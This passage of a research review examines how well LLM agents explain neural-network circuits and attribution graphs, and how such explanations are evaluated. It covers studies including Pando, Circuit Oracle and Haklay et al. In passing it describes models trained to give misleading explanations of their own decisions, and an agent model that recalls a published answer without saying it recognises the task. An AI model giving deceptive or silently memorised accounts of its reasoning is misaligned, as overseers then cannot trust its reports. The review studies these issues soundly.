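That figure is much less reassuring than it looks, because the check doesn't test whether the feature labels are right. Eidt and Feldhus show the full check for one narrative, about the prompt "The capital of France is". One claim mentions a feature for "country-related terms" in layer 10, and it passes because the feature's label is "Identifying country-related terms". This confirms that Qwen copied the label correctly, but Qwen also wrote the label, which could be wrong.

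Another claim is that features in layers 19 and 20 are "building upon the earlier activations". This is a claim about edges, but the evidence given is that the labels match and that middle layers generally develop more abstract meanings. The narrative also describes a "transition from basic term recognition to a more nuanced comprehension", yet the features it cites in layers 19 and 20 have the same label, "country-related phrases", as one in layer 8. The idea of a transition seems to come from Qwen's prior information about language models in general, and the checker, which is also Qwen, accepts it for the same reason. The checker also accepts the claim that high activations suggest "strong confidence" in the output, on the grounds that late layers finalize the answer.

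Eidt and Feldhus tried to prevent this kind of self-approval by setting fixed rules for the checker and comparing claims directly with the data where possible. Those comparisons should catch a wrong layer number or an invented feature. They can't check a claim if the answer isn't in the stored data, which is the case for most explanations of *why* something happened.

Removing the traced features or paths changed the output probability substantially more than removing random ones. This gives some causal support for the choice of components in the circuits, but the narrative could still misdescribe what those components do.

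In a study with 18 computer science students, novices averaged 95% on questions about ELIA's pages, and those with the most experience averaged 100%. No comparison group used the pages without the written explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations helped. The scores also don't measure whether the explanations are accurate, since readers can understand a false one.

A better check would test whether the narrative changes when the evidence does. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, includes such a test. A language model wrote one set of explanations for 30 prompts using evidence from the trained predictor, and another using evidence from a predictor with random weights. The two sets agreed very little, so the language model wasn't just repeating general chemistry.

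The same idea would work for circuits. A researcher could keep the labels in the Oakland graph, shuffle the edges and ask for a new narrative. If the narrative stayed the same, the explainer model wasn't using the edges. A changed narrative would be only partly reassuring, since the model could respond to the edges and still misread them. A good explainer would also report that the shuffled graph no longer made sense.

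### Putting a question to the graph

Answering a specific question about a graph is a narrower task than writing a narrative that covers everything important in it. Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Oracle*, built a system of several agents that answers questions about a model in ordinary language, such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents explore the graph through tool calls, following edges from node to node, instead of receiving the whole graph as text.

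An agent has the graph's edges available, but it must choose which ones to follow and when to stop. On the Oakland graph, it could start at the "Sacramento" logit, look up what feeds it, and reach "say Sacramento". It could then follow one edge to "California" and another directly to "Oakland". An agent that stopped at "California" would miss the second route and might report that the model always identifies the state first.

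Tan and colleagues use existing language models without further training. Each task has a "skill", a set of written instructions paired with suitable tools. One tool steers transcoder features, so an agent can test an idea as well as read the graph. They tried the system on three safety-related tasks. One involves changing a model's behavior through interventions, and the other two involve finding out something about the model.

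In the first of these, the agents look for spurious features in the circuit of a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe trained to recognize professions from short biographies might, for example, rely on gender if most of the nurses in its training data are women. In the second, the agents have to find the secret word of a model trained to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it hints at the word but must not say it.

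On all three tasks, the system did about as well as, or better than, specialized methods that don't use the attribution graph. This is promising for a general tool, since the tasks were quite different. But matching a method that doesn't use the graph shows only that the agents can do the task, not that the graph helped them. To show that it helped, researchers would have to compare these results with those of the same agents given the same instructions but no graph.

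Simple methods can be hard to beat on tasks like these. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines a standard dataset of biographies in which gender is a misleading cue for a profession classifier. Deleting gender-related words from the biased training data, without using a circuit, gave a classifier that was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data from the start. But the researchers already knew that gender was the problem, whereas an agent reading a graph might have to discover it.

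Secret words can also be extracted from a model without a graph. *When activation oracles learn not to read* notes that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, have found hidden information in Taboo games.

An answer can also come from the surrounding text instead of the model's internals. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested for this by asking an oracle why a model had backtracked during a chain of reasoning. The researchers put a different mistake in the earlier reasoning but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. The oracle gave the correct new reason in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. Agents that read attribution graphs could also take their answers from the text, because they usually see the prompt too.

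### Does the graph improve the answer?

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) ran the comparison that would settle this, but with a simpler system than Circuit Oracle. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each input describes something in ten fields, such as a car's brand, color and price, and each rule depends on one to four of those fields.

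GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's decisions and proposed a rule to explain them. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was how often its answers matched the model's decisions. In some runs, GPT-5.1 also received circuit-tracer's output for the same ten inputs. In others, it received scores from relevance patching, a gradient-based method that estimates how much each field affects the decision.

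Some of the models had also learned to explain their decisions, either truthfully or by citing fields that didn't matter:

| Explanations the model learned to give | Ten decisions only | With circuit-tracer | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Truthful | 73.0% | 70.7% | 79.4% |
| Misleading | 75.0% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

The circuit-tracer output made no reliable difference. The gains from relevance patching show that useful information was available inside the models, so the problem was what the graphs contained or how GPT-5.1 used them. When models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, having them complete "yes, because" or "no, because" worked best, at 81.8%. Zhong and colleagues warn that a method can seem to read a model's internals well on tasks where asking the model would have worked just as well.

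This result may not generalize far, for two reasons. First, GPT-5.1 received the graphs as a block of text, filtered for features related to the fields and cut to about 200,000 tokens. An agent that could follow one path at a time might do better. Second, the training changed only the attention heads' query and value weights, and the standard graph does not explain attention patterns, so it may have missed part of what the models had learned.

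### Screening a thousand graphs

Patel and colleagues gave a language model the more modest job of finding graphs worth a person's time. They used 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, half of them with an extra sentence of context. To avoid trivial cases, they chose passages where Gemma-2 2B correctly predicted the next word but gave it a probability of at most 80%, and they excluded words like "the". Their pipeline grouped and named the features in every graph. Doing this for the whole set would cost about $30 to $60.

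GPT-5.4 then rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, with a one-sentence reason for each score:

- a hidden intermediate concept, or several steps of reasoning
- parallel or competing computations
- concepts more abstract than the words in the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person wouldn't expect
- any other interesting structure

Patel and colleagues used the ratings to cut the 1,000 graphs to 10, reviewed those by hand and found two of them interesting.

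In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". The graph contained groups of features related to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features may reflect planning ahead, as they suggest, but highways often run alongside rivers, so the features might also be a response to the words already in the prompt. The researchers don't report steering these features, which would at least show whether the features help to produce "Fork".

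The other prompt, about the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes*, ended with "the Academy Award for Best", and the model continued it with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, including animation and documentary, which suggests that the model was evaluating them in parallel.

GPT-5.4 judged the graphs without seeing any edges. It received the prompt, the predicted and correct words, the model's confidence, the names of the groups and descriptions of some of the most influential features. But for the first criterion, it had to judge whether a hidden concept is "load-bearing" for the answer, or whether the groups form a chain. A list containing "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento" looks like a chain whether or not the edges connect them that way. A high score therefore means that the names suggest an interesting mechanism, and a person still has to check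 the graph.

It's also hard to tell how much the screening helped, because Patel and colleagues don't report how many of the other 990 graphs were interesting. If only 2% of all the graphs were interesting, ten random ones would have less than a 2% chance of including two or more, which would mean the judge did well. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried by hand. At that rate, ten random graphs would include two or three interesting ones on average. The two studies used different models and prompts, and probably different standards, so the rate for these graphs could be much lower. Patel and colleagues could find out by mixing ten random graphs with the ten finalists and having someone review all twenty without knowing which were which.

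## Does matching a published human explanation show that an automated one is right?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay et al., 2026) argues that comparing an automatic explanation of a circuit with an existing human one is a poor test of the automatic explanation. Haklay and colleagues reach this conclusion even though their own system seemed to do well when they made this comparison for six circuits.

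### The indirect object circuit

The best known of the six circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, while John is the subject. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases.

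According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the name that appears only once:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
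3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the last two steps is good. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through the OV circuit of a name mover, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

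The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the right answer. Eight backup heads take over if the name movers are removed, and removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%.

### What the agent had to do

Haklay and colleagues gave their system the components of each circuit, so its task was to work out what each one does and then group those with the same role.

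| Circuit | Example of the task | Published account |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Name the person who receives the drink | 18 heads in 6 groups, without the backups |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | The same | 14 heads in 7 groups |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers in 2 groups |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | Complete "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | 8 heads in 3 groups |
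| Colored objects, a larger GPT-2 | Give the color of one of several objects in a list | 27 heads in 3 groups |
| Entity tracking, Llama 7B | Say what is in Box F after a list of boxes | 61 heads in 4 groups |

The system is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that studies one component at a time. It can view attention maps, patch activations between prompts, and use the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a component's output to show which tokens the component promotes. The agent starts with some attention and logit-lens results. In each round it proposes two to five hypotheses, designs experiments to tell them apart, and revises them based on the results. It can write new prompts, and it is instructed to do some patching. It finishes with a description of one to three sentences. In a separate step, a language model reads all the descriptions and sorts the components into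 groups.

In one run, the agent examined head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover. At the final "to", the head put more than 80% of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. The agent then tried other verbs (such as "talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients by attending to the person who isn't acting.

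The agent's description is close to the published role, but it attributes too much to the head. In the account by Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads determine which name to avoid, and the name mover head copies the remaining name. An agent that examines one head at a time can easily attribute the effect of earlier heads to the head it is examining. In its longer write-up, the agent also claims that the head carries information about structure and not about which name it is, which is hard to reconcile with the head's observed copying of names. A judge could reasonably mark the description right or wrong.

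### The scores

Haklay and colleagues used three measures of accuracy:

- **Component functionality** is the share of components whose description matches the published role.
- **Component assignment** is the share of components that end up in the right group.
- **Cluster functionality** is the share of groups whose description matches the role of the corresponding published group.

GPT-5 judged whether the system's descriptions matched the published ones. The scores for grouping heads and for describing them can differ. If the system groups all three name mover heads together but calls them "verb detectors", it gets full marks for the grouping and none for the description.

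A simpler baseline system used the same model but wrote its explanations in a single pass over a fixed set of evidence. The agent made 6,382 tool calls but did only about as well. So the extra experiments either added little or added something the scores couldn't detect. Haklay and colleagues give three reasons to distrust the scores.

### The published answer may be wrong or incomplete

Comparing an automated explanation with a published one is a good test only if the published one is right. Haklay and colleagues checked some of the cases where their system's output differed from the experts' label, and found that the label was not always accurate. For example, the one "previous-token" head in the Pythia circuit attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 cases.

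The Pythia circuit comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The paper's previous-token score is a head's average attention to the preceding token across all positions. A head could score fairly well and still attend mostly to something else at the position that matters for the task. However, the 42% figure may be too harsh, since a head's strongest attention weight is sometimes idle attention to the first token.

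In the entity-tracking circuit, the published label fits some heads very well and others poorly. The circuit's largest group has 40 heads labeled "value fetcher", meaning that they should attend to the object in the correct box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Of the 40 heads, 28 attended most to the correct object less than half the time. One did so in only 17% of examples, and its top output was an object from the wrong box in 66% of examples. Another attended most to the correct object in 89% of examples, and its top output was an object from the wrong box in only 2%.

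The label may still be right for the group, since 40 heads together could fetch the right object even if many of them are unreliable. But in the test an agent has to give the role of each head, and it would lose marks for correctly reporting that one of these heads usually promotes the wrong object.

The indirect object circuit has similar problems. Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 a negative name mover and guessed that it helps the model hedge its bets. *Copy Suppression* later showed that the head's behavior on this task is one case of a broader role, which is to stop the model from repeating words it was about to copy. That role accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. An agent that discovered the broader role independently would have a better explanation than the original one, but a judge looking for "negative name mover" might not recognize it.

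The same finding makes the groups in the Pythia circuit look somewhat arbitrary. The circuit has one negative name mover, one "negative copy suppression" head and one "positive copy suppression" head, each in its own group. All three lower the logits of words they attend to. The last two differ mainly in whether they suppress the right answer or the wrong one. It would be reasonable to group all three together, but a system that did so would score lower on assignment.

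Wang and colleagues say that they ran out of time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, and that they didn't understand how the S-inhibition heads choose where to attend. Their circuit also failed its hardest test, which showed that the full model was using something the circuit left out. In this test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, looking for sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently. In the worst case, the gap between the circuit and the model was 3.09 logits, compared with the model's normal preference of 3.56 logits for the right name.

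The three-step account also doesn't cover nearby prompts. If an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes in the middle, both names appear twice, and removing duplicates leaves no answer. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such prompts to test how far the circuit depends on the indirect object appearing only once. The model did worse on them but still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. An agent that explored these prompts might reach a more general description than the one it is graded against.

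Papers that cite the work tend to leave out these reservations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says researchers were able to describe the "full circuit" causally. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses the published groups of heads as its reference circuit, although it also searches for heads to add or remove.

The published roles may still be mostly right. The name movers, for example, passed several independent tests. But when an automated explanation differs from the experts' explanation, either could be wrong, and someone has to run new experiments to find out which.

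### The score ignores how the system got there

Two systems can give the same answer after very different research. The agent tested its ideas on prompts beyond those it was given, including one in which a company sends a proposal to a client, while the single-pass system couldn't test anything. If both write "copies the recipient's name", they get the same score.

A new circuit has no published explanation to compare with, so a reader has to judge an automated one by the experiments behind it. Judging by the answer alone is reasonable when the answer is already known, as it is for the indirect object circuit, but such circuits don't need to be explained again. A system that guesses well on famous circuits may be much less useful on new ones than a system that tests its guesses.

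Still, this argument doesn't show that the agent's research was good. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to refine its hypotheses a key advantage, but they had no measure of research quality to confirm this.

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes MechEvalAgent, an unfinished system that reviews the work of interpretability agents. It checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings generalize. An agent could pass the first two checks and still misread its results, so the third check matters most for judging whether an explanation is right.

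### The model may already know the answer

Claude Opus 4.1's training data probably included descriptions of the indirect object circuit. To check, Haklay and colleagues asked the model to describe the circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It named the paper, listed the heads and explained their roles. For the five groups from duplicate-token heads to name movers, it listed all 16 published heads and two incorrect ones, both among the duplicate-token heads.

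GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. It named two of the three name movers and correctly identified head 10.7 as a negative name mover. However, it credited the paper to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, and it listed an S-inhibition head that isn't in the circuit.

This kind of memory is easy to overlook. Claude never mentioned during its analyses that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, though the single-pass system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, even though the model behind both could recite most of it. So an imperfect score and different wording don't show that the model was working from the evidence.

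A model can also guess the published explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it said each time that it didn't recognize the circuit, but still suggested that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads carry this forward, and late heads fetch the object when the prompt names the box. This broadly matches the published account. There are only so many sensible ways to do the task, and few circuits have been studied closely enough to serve as tests.

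### Scrambling the evidence

A model that was only reciting should give the same explanation whatever its experiments show. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the indirect object circuit by mixing each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The noise level α ranges from 0, where the evidence is intact, to 1, where it is completely scrambled. Both systems ran three times at each of seven levels.

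Accuracy hardly changed until α reached about 0.7, and then it fell sharply for both systems. This is good evidence against pure recitation.

The lack of any early decline may reflect memory, but a simpler explanation is that a careful reader could still see the pattern despite the noise. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, "Mary" keeps about 0.27, and a random token from the vocabulary gets 0.63. The random token is likely to make no sense and to change from one prompt to the next, while the right name keeps appearing. Haklay and colleagues point out that the results at low noise fit both memory and an ability to find the pattern despite the noise.

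The test also can't rule out a mixture of the two. Claude may need to see a head attending to "Mary" before it remembers what name movers do. Memory could then supply the rest of the explanation, including parts that the experiments didn't establish. Scrambled evidence wouldn't prompt that memory, so accuracy would fall, as it did here. The agent also had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have set aside what it knew when the results conflicted with it.

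Renumbering the heads within each layer would be one way to separate these possibilities. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference to the model, but the head that Claude memorized as 9.9 would have a different number. If accuracy stayed the same, Claude wasn't relying on memorized numbers, though it could still be relying on a memorized account of the overall algorithm. Circuits with planted mechanisms avoid that problem because there is no published account to memorize.

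### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. They swap the QK circuits of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, then do the same with the OV circuits. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P is the original distribution over next tokens, Q the distribution after the swap and M their average, then

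JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

With logarithms to base 2, its square root runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no tokens in common.

Suppose a model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%. Swapping the QK circuits of two heads changes this to 50% each, and swapping their OV circuits changes it to 80% and 20%. The square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergences from the original output, measured in bits, are about 0.38 and 0.12, and the distance between the heads is their average, 0.25. The two heads copy in much the same way but attend to different places.

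Haklay and colleagues calculated this distance for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the task. They gave each grouping a silhouette score, which is higher when the groups are more cohesive. They left out the greater-than circuit, whose published account has only one group of attention heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent: mean (best) | Single pass: mean (best) | Correlation with expert agreement |
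|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

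The expert groups beat random groups on all five circuits, so the distance captures some of what people found. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 10.0 was closer to the other name movers than to heads from other groups. The automatic groups also beat random ones on average, but on entity tracking even the best automatic run scored well below the expert groups.

The expert scores are low in absolute terms, and the one for colored objects is close to zero. Either the published groups for colored objects don't have distinct functions, or the swaps fail to detect the difference. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored far higher than the experts. That could mean the published grouping can be improved, but each of those runs was the best of several whose scores varied a lot.

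The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation, which shows whether runs with tighter groups also agreed more with the experts on which heads belong together. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.74 means that the two measures put about 87% of pairs of runs in the same order. On the Pythia circuit, the value of 0.03 means about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The Pythia result is hard to interpret because this is also the circuit with the doubtful previous-token label and the three similar suppression heads. The measure's disagreement with the published groups could mean that the groups are poor or that the measure is bad. Four of the seven groups also contain only one head, so a silhouette score can't show how similar their members are to each other.

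A small distance doesn't always mean that two heads do the same job. If neither head matters for the task, swapping them will change very little, whatever they do. Backup heads could also hide the damage from a swap. Conversely, two heads with the same role may read their inputs from different parts of the residual stream, especially if they are in different layers. Swapping them would then do harm even though one description fits both.

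The score also assumes that each head belongs to one group. In the published entity-tracking circuit, head 11.23 belongs to three.

The most important limitation of the swap test is that it does not evaluate the descriptions. A group containing the three name movers would get the same score whether a system labeled it "heads that detect verbs" or "heads that copy names". Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent grouping from several runs. Someone would still have to check the labels by another method, for instance by using each one to predict what the heads will do on new prompts.

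## How well do agents explain circuits whose true workings are known?

Researchers can avoid doubtful reference explanations by building a model around an algorithm they choose, so that they know what each component does. Khan and colleagues used 84 such models to test how well agents explain circuits. They then tried the same method on a circuit that an ordinary language model had learned.

### Building a model around an algorithm

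The first step uses the compiler from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which turns a program into a transformer's weights. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of a transformer. The running-fraction model from the start of this report comes from a program that marks each x and then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

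Tracr works out which operations depend on which and what values each can produce. Operations within one position, like the marking, become MLPs, and operations across positions, like the averaging, become attention heads. In each head, the QK circuit implements the rule for selecting positions and the OV circuit implements the averaging. Tracr then assigns the components to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and fills in the weights. The running-fraction model's stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

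Compiled models are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore train a new transformer to keep the compiled model's causal structure while developing more natural weights. The training has three goals:

- **Behavior:** The new model must give the right output.
- **Interchange:** If researchers replace a variable in the compiled model with its value on another input, and do the same to the matching component in the new model, the outputs must agree. With marks from "a a a x", for example, the output for "x a c x" must become 0, 0, 0, 1/4.
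- **Strictness:** Replacing the activity of a component outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

The strictness goal is new. Without it, a model could pass the interchange test while unlisted components also influenced the answer, as Gupta and colleagues found. They trained their 16 main models until the interchange and strictness tests succeeded on all the validation data. These models' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained models. However, setting unlisted components to zero could still change the output, although setting them to their average activity did not. Gupta and colleagues note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable, but they accept that the circuits may not be entirely true.

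### The benchmark

Khan and colleagues wrote an answer key for 84 of these models and called the result AgenticInterpBench. They left out two models of indirect object identification because of the memorization problem described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The circuits have between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94. Each of the 163 components has a written role and one of five tags:

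| Tag | Type | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Head | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Router | Head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

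The agent receives the list of components and up to five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to tag each component, describe its role, and then describe the model's task. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts. On a sample of 10 circuits, these grades agreed well with those of two human judges.

### One pass through the loop

Khan and colleagues' agent is called HyVE, for "hypothesize, validate, explain". It studies one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it explained the MLP in the running-fraction model as follows:

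1. **Observe.** It wrote code to compare the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The outputs for x and for other letters were about 2.65 apart, whereas those for two other letters differed by at most 0.07.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is x.
3. **Validate.** It replaced the MLP's output at an x with its output at another letter, and then did the reverse. The model's answer changed by 97% and 99% of the amount that a full switch would produce, so the agent accepted the hypothesis.
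4. **Classify.** Only now did it see the five tags. It chose "indicator", which was correct.
5. **Summarize.** After studying both components, it described the task as reporting the proportion of tokens so far that are x.

If a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a total of three hypotheses. It has five attempts to run its code at each observation or validation stage.

The attention head was harder to explain. One description received half credit because it correctly said that the head combines the marks into a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends more to positions containing x. The head attends equally to all positions so far. On "x a a a", equal attention gives the correct answer of 1/4, while giving the x twice as much attention as each other letter would give 2/5.

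One of HyVE's planned tests of this head was to replace its output with an average and see whether the error depended on the true fraction. This test could confirm that the head matters, but it would give a similar result whether the head's attention was equal or unequal.

### What the four models achieved

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
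| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Hypotheses grounded in observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 0.64. The agents couldn't have planned this, since they didn't know how common each tag was, but Qwen's 0.67 is still hardly evidence of understanding. Qwen's role descriptions scored only 0.25.

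The role descriptions are the best measure of whether an agent understood the circuit. A partly correct description gets half credit, so a score of 0.59 could mean that most descriptions were only partly correct.

An agent can often describe a circuit's task correctly without understanding the circuit, because it can infer the task from the examples. HyVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. But examples alone can't show which mechanism a circuit uses. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two compiled models that detect the letter a followed by b. One uses a single joint rule, and the other checks separately for a previous a and a current b. The two models gave identical outputs at all 98 positions across all sequences of up to four letters.

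### Where the explanations fail

Human raters looked at 17 components to find out where the agents went wrong. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, but Qwen often added details it had not observed. In one benchmark case, an agent saw that a few neurons dominated an MLP's activity and proposed that the MLP detects spam by aggregating information from earlier tokens, but its test plan ignored the claim about aggregation.

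The stronger models had most of their trouble later. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests were often indirect or incomplete. Common errors included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the supplied tools and miscounting positions because of the marker at the start of the text. An agent can retry after an error, so a failed run doesn't always mean a failed test, but GPT-5.4 still left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did.

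The plan ratings are also the least certain figures in the table. The two human raters agreed only modestly on them, with a weighted kappa of 0.37 compared with 0.83 for role descriptions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Khan and colleagues then removed one stage of HyVE at a time:

| Model | Roles: full | Roles: no observation | Roles: no validation | Tasks: full | Tasks: no observation | Tasks: no validation |
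|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Validation clearly helped Claude and Gemini, the two models whose code usually ran. The other two did slightly worse with it, but that could be due to chance. When Khan and colleagues repeated the full procedure three times on 31 circuits, GPT-5.4's task score had a standard deviation of 0.04.

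Even Claude and Gemini kept most of their score for role descriptions without any validation. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the agent tested it. A comparison of HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, supports this. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code the same model HyVE used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same information about 31 circuits, but no prescribed workflow. It matched HyVE on task descriptions, at about 77%, and did worse on tags and roles. It ran a causal test on only 15 of the 31 circuits. For 12 others it relied on observation alone, and for four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

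### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The natural circuit comes from *All for One*, in which Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B completes sums of three numbers, such as "42 + 20 + 15 =". In nearly the first half of the layers, they prevented tokens from exchanging information about the particular sum. They then let the last token gather information from the others only in layers 15 and 16, and made it finish the calculation alone. The restricted model was right on 99.5% of the prompts that the full model answered correctly.

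Khan and colleagues selected ten components of Llama-3-8B for the agents to explain. The earlier study hadn't given roles for individual components, so they worked these out by intervening on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly:

| Component | Role in the answer key | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Moves the first number to the last token | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Moves the second number | 37% |
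| Head 15.3 | Moves the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98%; 41% if 15.3 is also gone |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | No drop alone; 12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are also gone |
| Layer 20 MLP | Builds features that the sum needs | 74% |
| Layer 29 and 31 MLPs | Carry a signal for the answer but aren't needed | 100% and 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | The same | 100% each |

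Khan and colleagues included the last four components as decoys. For example, the logit lens shows the right answer among the top five tokens promoted by the layer 31 MLP on 57% of prompts. An agent that relied on this result alone would conclude that the MLP writes the answer, but the model hardly needs this MLP.

Three people rated the role descriptions, and the majority decided. The last column converts their ratings to the benchmark's scale, with half marks for partly correct descriptions:

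| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Compiled circuits | Addition circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

A causal test led Claude to revise its explanation of head 16.1. The head attends mostly to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was the main route for that number. Removing the head had no effect, which refuted the idea. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell.

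Gemini often mistook a signal correlated with the answer for a cause of it. At least three of the seven components it got wrong were not decoys, since there were only four decoys. The instructions may also have contributed if Khan and colleagues used HyVE's standard prompt, which describes the listed components as causally relevant to the task. That is true of the compiled circuits but not of the decoys, so the agents would have had to discover that part of the prompt was wrong.

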